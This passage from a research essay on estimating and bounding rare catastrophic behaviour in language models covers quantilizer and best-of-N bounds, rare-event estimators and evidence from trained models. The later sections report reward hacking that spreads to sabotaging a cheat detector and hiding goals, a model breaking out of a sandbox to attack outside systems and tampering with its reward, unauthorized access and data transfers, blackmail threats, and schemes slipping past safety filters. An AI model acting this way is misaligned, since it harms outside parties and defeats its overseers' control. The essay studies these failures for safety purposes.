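of the time, or about N·p·m while that number is small. With p = one in a million, a filter that misses 1% of catastrophes lowers the ceiling for best-of-100 from one in 10,000 to about one in a million. The same hundredfold reduction in p would lower the worst case under a one-nat KL limit only from 9.5% to 6.8%. Filtering is therefore far more valuable when the selection method also caps density ratios.

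But a filter can perform well on the base's catastrophes and still make no difference after selection. In the earlier mix of 99% low-scoring blunders and 1% high-scoring schemes, a filter that caught every blunder and missed every scheme would catch 99% of the catastrophes in a test sample drawn from γ. Best-of-100 would have discarded almost all the blunders anyway, so it returns a scheme about once in a million answers with or without the filter. The relevant miss rate is for high-scoring catastrophes, which are the hardest to collect for a test.

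A stricter threshold may not help either. It can remove safe responses that would have beaten the remaining unsafe ones, which lowers S in the bounds above. If the filter rates a scheme as completely safe, any threshold that removes it also removes every response rated less safe.

Wachi and colleagues also prove a limit on the unsafe share that remains after filtering, which is at most

(filter's root-mean-square error)² / (b² · share of draws that pass),

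where b is the filter's threshold. With b = 0.95 and 83% of draws passing, roughly as in their experiment, guaranteeing an unsafe share below one in a million would require an error below about 0.0009. The developer would have to establish that figure for an average that includes the rare responses, and a test sample will usually contain none of them.

A second filter helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. Two filters that each miss 1% of schemes would together miss 0.01% if their errors were independent, but still 1% if both missed the same schemes. Two classifiers trained on similar examples of harmful text could easily make the same mistakes, and a scheme unlike any of those examples might pass both.

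## Measuring rare harm in language models

A quantilizer's catastrophe rate is at most p/q, and the rate for best-of-N is at most about N·p, so the usefulness of both bounds depends on how well the designers know p. The obvious way to estimate p for a language model is to sample answers and count the harmful ones.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose n independent samples contain no failure. If the true rate is p, a run like this has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level:

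p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n independent samples contain no catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the catastrophe rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A 0.01-quantilizer can make a catastrophe up to 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so showing that its catastrophe rate stays below one in a million takes about 300 million base samples with no catastrophe. Each tenfold reduction in q multiplies that number by ten.

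A base distribution that meets the requirement can still fail this test. If p is one in a billion, a tenth of the allowed one in a hundred million, 300 million samples have a 26% chance of containing a failure. A single failure raises the upper limit on p to 1.6 in a hundred million, which is above the allowed rate. A test that allows one failure needs about 474 million samples.

A large developer could generate that many answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, so 300 million is about three hours of traffic. Judging the answers is harder. An automatic judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise 30,000 false alarms. People could read those, but they couldn't read every answer the judge passed to find harm it missed.

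If a policy is constrained only by a one-nat KL limit, keeping its worst-case rate of catastrophic actions below one in a million would require the base distribution's rate, p, to be below about one in 10^434,000. No test would be large enough to confirm a rate that low.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Many safety tests draw only one or a few answers to each request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained chat models 313 plainly worded harmful requests and drew 10,000 answers to each. An automatic judge scored the answers from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

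| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one greedy answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A greedy answer always uses the most probable next token, whereas the 10,000 answers came from random sampling. Part of the rise could therefore come from requests where harmful answers are fairly common but never the greedy choice. However, the number of affected requests kept growing with more samples, so many of the rates must be low. The ranking of models also changed, with Llama-3.1-8B looking safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first but less safe after about 1,000 samples per request.

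The percentages in the last column are shares of requests, and they can be high even when harmful answers are rare. A request that draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries on average has a 63% chance of counting as affected. Llama-3.1-8B never gave a harmful answer to 26% of requests, but the rule of three allows a rate of up to three in 10,000 for each of them. If a 0.01-quantilizer used this model as its base, the guarantee would allow harmful answers to those requests up to 3% of the time.

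### Borrowing samples from a more harmful model

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate rare probabilities with fewer samples. The researchers sample from a second model, g, that gives harmful answers more often than the tested model, γ. They then count each harmful answer x as

γ(x)/g(x)

of a failure, count harmless answers as zero, and average over all the samples. The result is correct on average, provided that g can produce every harmful answer γ can.

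For example, suppose γ gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and g makes each of those answers 1,000 times as likely. A sample of 500 answers from g then contains about 50 harmful ones. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from γ would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

Angell and colleagues built their second models by modifying the tested ones. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also measured how often two models flattered the user or made up facts in response to harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling did at least as well as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and it helped most with the rarer behaviour.

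The comparison with ordinary sampling becomes weak at harm rates of about one in 10,000. If one of 10,000 sampled answers to a request is harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. The researchers also left out requests with no harmful answers. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which ordinary sampling could not check.

Estimates can also be far too low without warning. Suppose γ gives harmful answers at a total rate of one in 10,000, and half of them are of a kind that g produces only once in 100,000 samples. A run of 500 samples will miss that kind 99.5% of the time, and the estimate will then be half the true rate. In the remaining runs, one such answer has so much weight that the estimate is about 100 times too high. The estimates average to the true rate over many runs, even though nearly all of them are too low. Yang, Mittal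 and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that their own method has the same limitation, because the weights in a sample can't show that it covers kinds of failure nobody has seen.

A 20-fold saving would reduce the 300 million samples to 15 million. But those samples would give an estimate of p rather than an upper limit like the one from the rule of three, because γ may produce failures that are missing from g's samples.

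### Rewording the request

Angell and colleagues also had another chatbot, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to trick the model. The estimated rate of harmful answers often changed with the wording by several orders of magnitude. The table shows one request, for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes.

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
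|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.9 in a million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1 in a million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 in a million | 45% |

Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect of rewording, and the lowest figures in the table are too small to check. The researchers therefore tested 100 of the requests by ordinary sampling, with 100 answers to each wording. This confirmed the effect, though its exact size is uncertain. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst rewording for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

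It is therefore risky to state a model's p without saying which requests it covers. With Phi-4 as the base, a 0.01-quantilizer would have a ceiling on the probability of harm of about one in 10,000 for the original request and no useful ceiling for the rewording. If users chose evenly among the 25 rewordings and only the worst one produced harm, the average rate would be 0.76%, about 8,000 times the rate for the original wording. A developer who sampled only one wording could measure its rate precisely and still misjudge the risk in use by a factor of thousands.

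### Forecasting the worst query

Developers can't test every query, so Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict the worst one from a small sample in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A query's *elicitation probability* is the probability that a sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. Once this probability, p, reaches q, the ceiling p/q is 100%, and the quantilizer's guarantee gives no protection on that query.

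The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores, plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the top query in a much larger set. Theory predicts a straight line for one broad class of distributions, and Jones and colleagues found that the scores often followed one.

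Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of one in a billion, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one in a million. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 20.7 to 13.8. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the most dangerous query in 10,000 has a probability of one in 10,000, and the most dangerous in 100,000 has about one in 500. A developer who had seen only the first 1,000 queries might not have expected a probability that high.

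For the main tests, the researchers generated up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

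The average error over all sample sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average, if both figures cover the same forecasts. Errors this large make the method more useful for deciding where to look for rare harm than for certifying that a model is safe.

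In most of these tests, the behaviour was producing one particular sentence, whose probability can be calculated directly from the model's outputs. A model can give the same information in many different wordings, so the probability of one sentence can be far below the probability of harm. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used repeated sampling and counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was just 0.17 orders of magnitude, but sampling can only measure elicitation probabilities that are already fairly high.

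The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which fails if users adapt their queries to what works. Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their own estimates, using 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst of the remaining requests. The predictions were accurate, but a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups, so the result is weak evidence about new topics.

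*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains a model so that forecasts of its worst case become more accurate. The training applies a correction only if it would lower the task's risk score, so the model can't become more predictable by becoming more dangerous.

### How rare an event can the newer methods reach?

Several estimators from the second half of 2026 are designed for much rarer events. For each of them, and for the method of Angell and colleagues, the table shows the rarest events for which the researchers had an independent check.

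| Method | What it measures | Models | Rarest checked events | What accuracy depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers to a fixed request | Five chat models | About 10⁻⁴ | The second model fails in the same ways |
| Parulekar and Liu | One word fragment ranking first after random text | Transformers with 1 to 4 layers | 10⁻⁹ | A fitted curve matches the network's internal activity |
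| Yang and colleagues | Specified features of the output, such as a given token | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 2.6B | 10⁻⁹ | The search signal covers every way the event can happen |
| Liu and colleagues | Toxic stories and harmful answers | A 33-million-parameter story model, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | About 10⁻⁵ for stories, 10⁻³ for harmful answers | Partial answers give some sign of where they are heading |

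The methods that can estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion do so for events that a program can recognize exactly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used a benchmark built by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, who had run each small network on about 4.3 billion random inputs to get reference probabilities. A one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times in that many inputs, so its reference probability has a relative standard error of nearly 50%.

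The benchmark also shows how estimators fail. Methods that searched for inputs triggering the rarest events often found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Another older method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method was closer to the truth on average but erred in both directions. For a catastrophe, a designer might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates, since p sets the ceiling on risk and too low an estimate gives false assurance. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

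Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events. For the simplest kind, which only required certain tokens to appear, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, even counting training. On GPT-2, for events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates made with 128 samples each after training were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average across events. In their tests, the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which explores variations on whole texts, found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

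This efficiency depends on a search signal that someone has to design. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest searching for delete commands, since every such event contains one. A signal that is too broad wastes samples, while one that is too narrow can steer the search away from some of the failures, in which case the estimate will usually be too low. This is a serious problem for catastrophes nobody has imagined.

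Liu and colleagues generate many answers at once with the original model, without using a second one. They pause at intervals and group the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in harm, then copy answers in the sparse groups and drop some from the crowded ones. Each answer has a weight that is split equally among its copies, so if an answer with a weight of 1/100 becomes ten copies, each has a weight of 1/1,000. A poor grouping makes the estimate noisier, but the estimate is still correct on average because copying and dropping don't change a group's total weight.

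On one toxic-story prompt, ordinary sampling gave a reference rate of 12.4 in a million, and the closest version of the new method averaged 12.5 in a million over 40 runs. The close agreement is partly luck, because the reference rate comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million samples. The standard deviation across individual runs was also larger than the rate itself, at 20.7 in a million. The new method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

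The method may be most useful for letting researchers reuse its samples if they later widen the definition of harm. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference rate from 44 to 289 in a million. The best version of their method gave an estimate of 285 for the new rate. Two methods that had concentrated their samples on the narrower definition gave 113 and 121.

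### Judges, known harms and the choice of base

A judge's errors limit what any of these methods can measure. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the measured rate will be at least about that high even if p is zero, unless people check the flagged answers. Missed harm is a worse problem because more sampling doesn't reveal it. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades detection. The measured p would then leave out the schemes that selection is most likely to amplify.

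Every estimator also needs a definition of the event it counts. Evidence that p is small therefore covers only listed harms, although the quantilizer's guarantee also applies to unlisted ones. The experiments above mostly concern misuse, toxic text and simple word patterns. One answer that Angell and colleagues' judge scored 0.75 gave general steps for making a fake passport, which is harmful but far from catastrophic. Their tests also used single replies without extended reasoning, so they don't cover plans that an agent carries out over many steps.

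The tested chat models had also been through safety training. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* explains that this pushes undesirable answers towards the tail of the distribution. The rates therefore describe a base policy only when further selection starts from these models, as when a developer runs best-of-N on a finished chat model. For a developer about to begin reward training, the relevant p is that of the model before that training, and it could be much higher. Jones and colleagues included the base models of two Claude systems in their main forecasts, but their published averages pool all four models.

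To find out how much reward training changed the rate of a rare behaviour, a developer would have to measure the rate before and after training with the same queries and the same judge. Ten failures from each model would give the amplification factor, the ratio of the two rates, to within a factor of about 2.4 with 95% confidence. If the base model's failure rate were one in a million, finding ten failures in it would take about ten million samples.

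Importance sampling takes less compute when training has made the behaviour more common, because the trained policy can serve as the second model. The developer samples from it, keeps the harmful answers, and calculates how likely the base was to give each one. This estimates the base's p without sampling from the base. The method works badly for harms that training has suppressed, because the trained policy rarely produces them, and a developer who relied on it alone would underestimate how dangerous the base was.

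## Evidence from trained and deployed models

When a trained model rarely does something harmful, the base model may have done it about as often, or reward training may have amplified or created the behaviour. Amplifying and creating a behaviour differ only in degree, because a language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability. In practice, a behaviour counts as new if the base model was so unlikely to produce it that training could not have found it by sampling and must have reached it by generalizing from something else.

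### The KL penalty in current training

Several developers weakened or dropped the KL penalty in 2025. DeepSeek kept one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), but with a weight of only 0.001. For a reward between 0 and 1, the exact optimal policy can then make an output up to e^1,000 times as likely as the reference model does, so the penalty sets no practical limit. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, or about 25 times over roughly 10,000 steps. ByteDance and Tsinghua University researchers removed the penalty in *DAPO* (2025), arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Mistral also removed it in *Magistral* (2025), having found that the policy drifted far even with the penalty and that storing a reference model wasn't worth the compute. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek varied the penalty by subject and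 found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

These reports mostly concern models with downloadable weights. The leading closed developers publish much less about how they train.

Resetting the anchor to the current policy can make catastrophic actions much more likely than a single KL budget of the same total size would allow. Suppose a catastrophic action has a base probability of one in a million and the policy may move one nat from the anchor before each reset. The action's worst-case probability is 9.5% after the first stage, 68% after the second and 100% after the third. A single budget of three nats from the original base would allow at most 26%.

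Without a KL penalty, the remaining restraints are even weaker. Most of these algorithms clip each update relative to the previous policy, not the base. Even if clipping limited every token's probability to a 1.2-fold increase per update, 100 updates could make a rare token about 83 million times more likely. Training does seem to stay somewhat close to the base on its own. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that, among policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning favours those with a small KL divergence from the starting model. That tendency might keep a rare action rare, but it does not limit how probable the action can become.

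### Pass-or-fail rewards

Much current training gives a reward of 1 for passing an automatic check and 0 for failing. As β approaches zero, the exact KL-regularized optimum becomes γ restricted to the answers that pass. If a share s of γ's answers pass, each becomes 1/s times as likely, as under a quantilizer with q = s. The amplification of a cheat that passes therefore depends on how often the base solves the task honestly. Suppose it cheats successfully once in 10,000 attempts:

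| Honest solutions under the base | Cheating after selection | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | 2 |
| 1% | 1% | 99 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 5,000 |
| None | 100% | 10,000 |

Amplification is greatest on tasks that the base can hardly solve, and on an impossible task only cheating earns reward. The table also assumes that training converges to the optimum nearest the base. Without a penalty, a policy that always cheats earns as much reward as one that always solves the task honestly, so the objective does not rule out the cheating policy, even in the first row.

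### Does training mostly reweight the base?

The main evidence concerns correct answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew many answers per problem from base models and their reward-trained versions. They compared *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the trained model initially solved five that the base model did not, but the base model solved all five when given 1,024 attempts at each.

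Karan and Du (2025) found in *Reasoning with Sampling* that changing how they sampled from the base model could achieve most of the gain from reinforcement learning. They sampled from a distribution proportional to the fourth power of the base's probabilities and used no reward. On the same 500 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with their method and 78.5% after reinforcement learning. If training only sharpened the base in this way, most rare texts would become even rarer, since a text half as likely as another would become one sixteenth as likely.

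Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) kept a KL penalty, reset the reference model periodically and trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed at every number of attempts tested. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. When they counted only right answers reached by sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on two sets of competition problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

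These results conflict less than they appear to. An answer with a base rate of one in 10,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing in 1,024 attempts, so a skill that looks new could be a rare one that training made more common. Reweighting the base model's existing answers explains much of what short training runs do, though longer runs on varied tasks probably go beyond it. But the comparisons use too few samples to detect behaviour as rare as the catastrophes of concern, and they count successes, which the reward is designed to favour. The losses at large k are at least as relevant, because they mean that training drops some of the base model's rare answers, and it might also drop rare harmful actions that earn no reward.

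Cheating is a closer analogue. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI reports training two Qwen 3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on coding tasks with exploitable checks. Across many variations of the training, the models learned to exploit the checks very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Such a prompt raises the base rate of cheating before training starts, so the result fits the view that a model must sample a behaviour before training can reinforce it.

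### When cheating spreads to other misconduct

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) reports a case in which reward training clearly increased harmful conduct. Researchers at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training runs that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its behaviour worsened on tests unrelated to the rewarded tasks. It reasoned about hiding its goals in about half of its responses to a simple question about them. When asked to help write a tool for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

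The training never rewarded sabotage. In the exact formula, which treats each prompt separately, rewards on coding tests have no effect on prompts of other kinds. But a network shares its parameters across prompts, so a reward for one kind of conduct can change others, as the arithmetic-puzzle experiments also suggested. In support of this explanation, when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The frequency of cheating therefore didn't determine how much other misconduct appeared.

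The researchers measured misconduct throughout training, and it was rare before the model learned to cheat. Misconduct therefore increased, but the early rate is too uncertain to give a usable amplification factor. For example, if a model sabotages the tool in none of 100 early tests, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, and a later rate of 12% would then imply a factor of at least four. If the early rate were one in a million, the factor would be 120,000. The researchers also partly determined the starting rate of cheating, because they supplied the documents.

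### Eighty exploitable environments

Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied more serious conduct in an August 2026 follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 real training environments that previous models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. They then placed it in simulated cybersecurity exercises, some modelled on real incidents. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside organizations to get answers, in one case after describing its target as real. It also tampered with its own reward. The starting checkpoint, before this training, never carried out an unauthorized attack.

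This comes closest to a direct before-and-after measurement of severe misconduct in a large model. Because both checkpoints were run through the same simulations, the added training is the likely cause of the difference. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the comparison more cautiously, saying that neither the starting model nor several public Claude models misbehaved *to the same degree*. Neither account gives the number of trials or a rate. If "never" meant zero attacks in 1,000 trials, the starting rate could still be three in 1,000, and a 0.01-quantilizer built on that checkpoint could then attack in up to 30% of exercises.

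The experiment also can't show whether training enlarged a small tendency to attack that the checkpoint already had, or taught a general tendency to seek high scores that led to attacks when an exercise made them possible. The second explanation seems more likely to be the main one, because the model's written reasoning was strongly aimed at satisfying the grader and the model behaved well in tests with no clear grader. Qi and colleagues also found no sign of self-preservation or research sabotage. They warn that ordinary alignment tests would hardly reveal a problem with this model, so a developer could measure a low average rate of harm and miss the situations where the rate is high.

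Anthropic's normal training has had milder versions of the problem. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to an imagined reviewer, a habit it had picked up from tasks whose prompts mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic could restart from a checkpoint that predated the habit only because training had introduced the habit or made it common. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks. It reports that tasks that a model can exploit, or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misconduct, as one would expect from the pass-or-fail table.

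Some misconduct seems to start before reward training, in the text a model learns to imitate. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company believes Claude's blackmail threats in some tests originated in internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. If so, Claude inherited the behaviour from the pretrained model. But this explanation doesn't establish how often the model showed the behaviour before reward training, and the rate may have changed a great deal since.

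### Incidents with a denominator

Real incidents are useful evidence because nobody planted the behaviour. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations that a contractor had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, and they ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's released models.

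The assessment reports two searches, which give very different incident rates. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The fourth incident was in transcripts that this search missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts, with 9.2 million reviewed more closely, found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Those incidents comprised seven runs, or about one in 69 million, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower than in the first search.

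Neither figure measures how often a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity, because most of those transcripts offered none. Anthropic estimated that rate by simulating the conditions of the most serious incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so their rate on real systems may be lower. For Mythos 5 at least, the harmful action appears to have been rare mainly because the situation was rare. A developer who used one in 69 million as p would therefore greatly underestimate the risk in another misconfigured evaluation.

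Calculating an amplification factor also requires the model's rate before reward training. Training only doubled the rate if an earlier checkpoint took the same action in 40% of simulated runs, but multiplied it by 800,000 if the checkpoint did so once in a million runs. Anthropic examined one contributing trait, the models' tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, and adding training environments aimed at alignment reduced it. This suggests that ordinary reward training did not amplify the trait, but it does not show how the rate of harmful actions changed, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

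Monitoring everyday use can also provide rates. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, reports that the model got around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions and transferred data without authorization in fewer than two in a million. One long task can involve hundreds of completions, so the risk per task can be much higher. At two in a million, a task with 500 completions would have up to a 0.1% chance of an unauthorized transfer. The figures describe what the monitors caught in the finished model, so they don't measure what training changed.

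### Unintended actions and an outside review

The incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, were less severe. Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around limits on access to data or web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and presents the cases as examples, grouped by type of behaviour. They show that such failures happen in a system used on a very large scale, but estimating their rate would require a count of the occasions on which Claude faced a similar obstacle. Estimating an amplification factor would also require the same count for an earlier checkpoint.

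Most of these actions helped Claude finish a task after something had blocked the intended route. Reward training could easily favour such actions, since a model that stops at an obstacle usually fails the task. But people also look for ways around obstacles, and a model that imitates them would do the same. We therefore can't tell where the behaviour came from by its type alone.

Later that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a review of what Anthropic's August risk report says about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed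 none of their conclusions. The review could not supply the missing base rate, because they had only a report to read and could not run an earlier checkpoint for comparison with the finished model. METR's separate investigation of the four cybersecurity incidents is more likely to supply it, because Anthropic agreed to give METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. But those transcripts would yield an amplification factor only if they included comparable exercises run on a checkpoint from before reward training.
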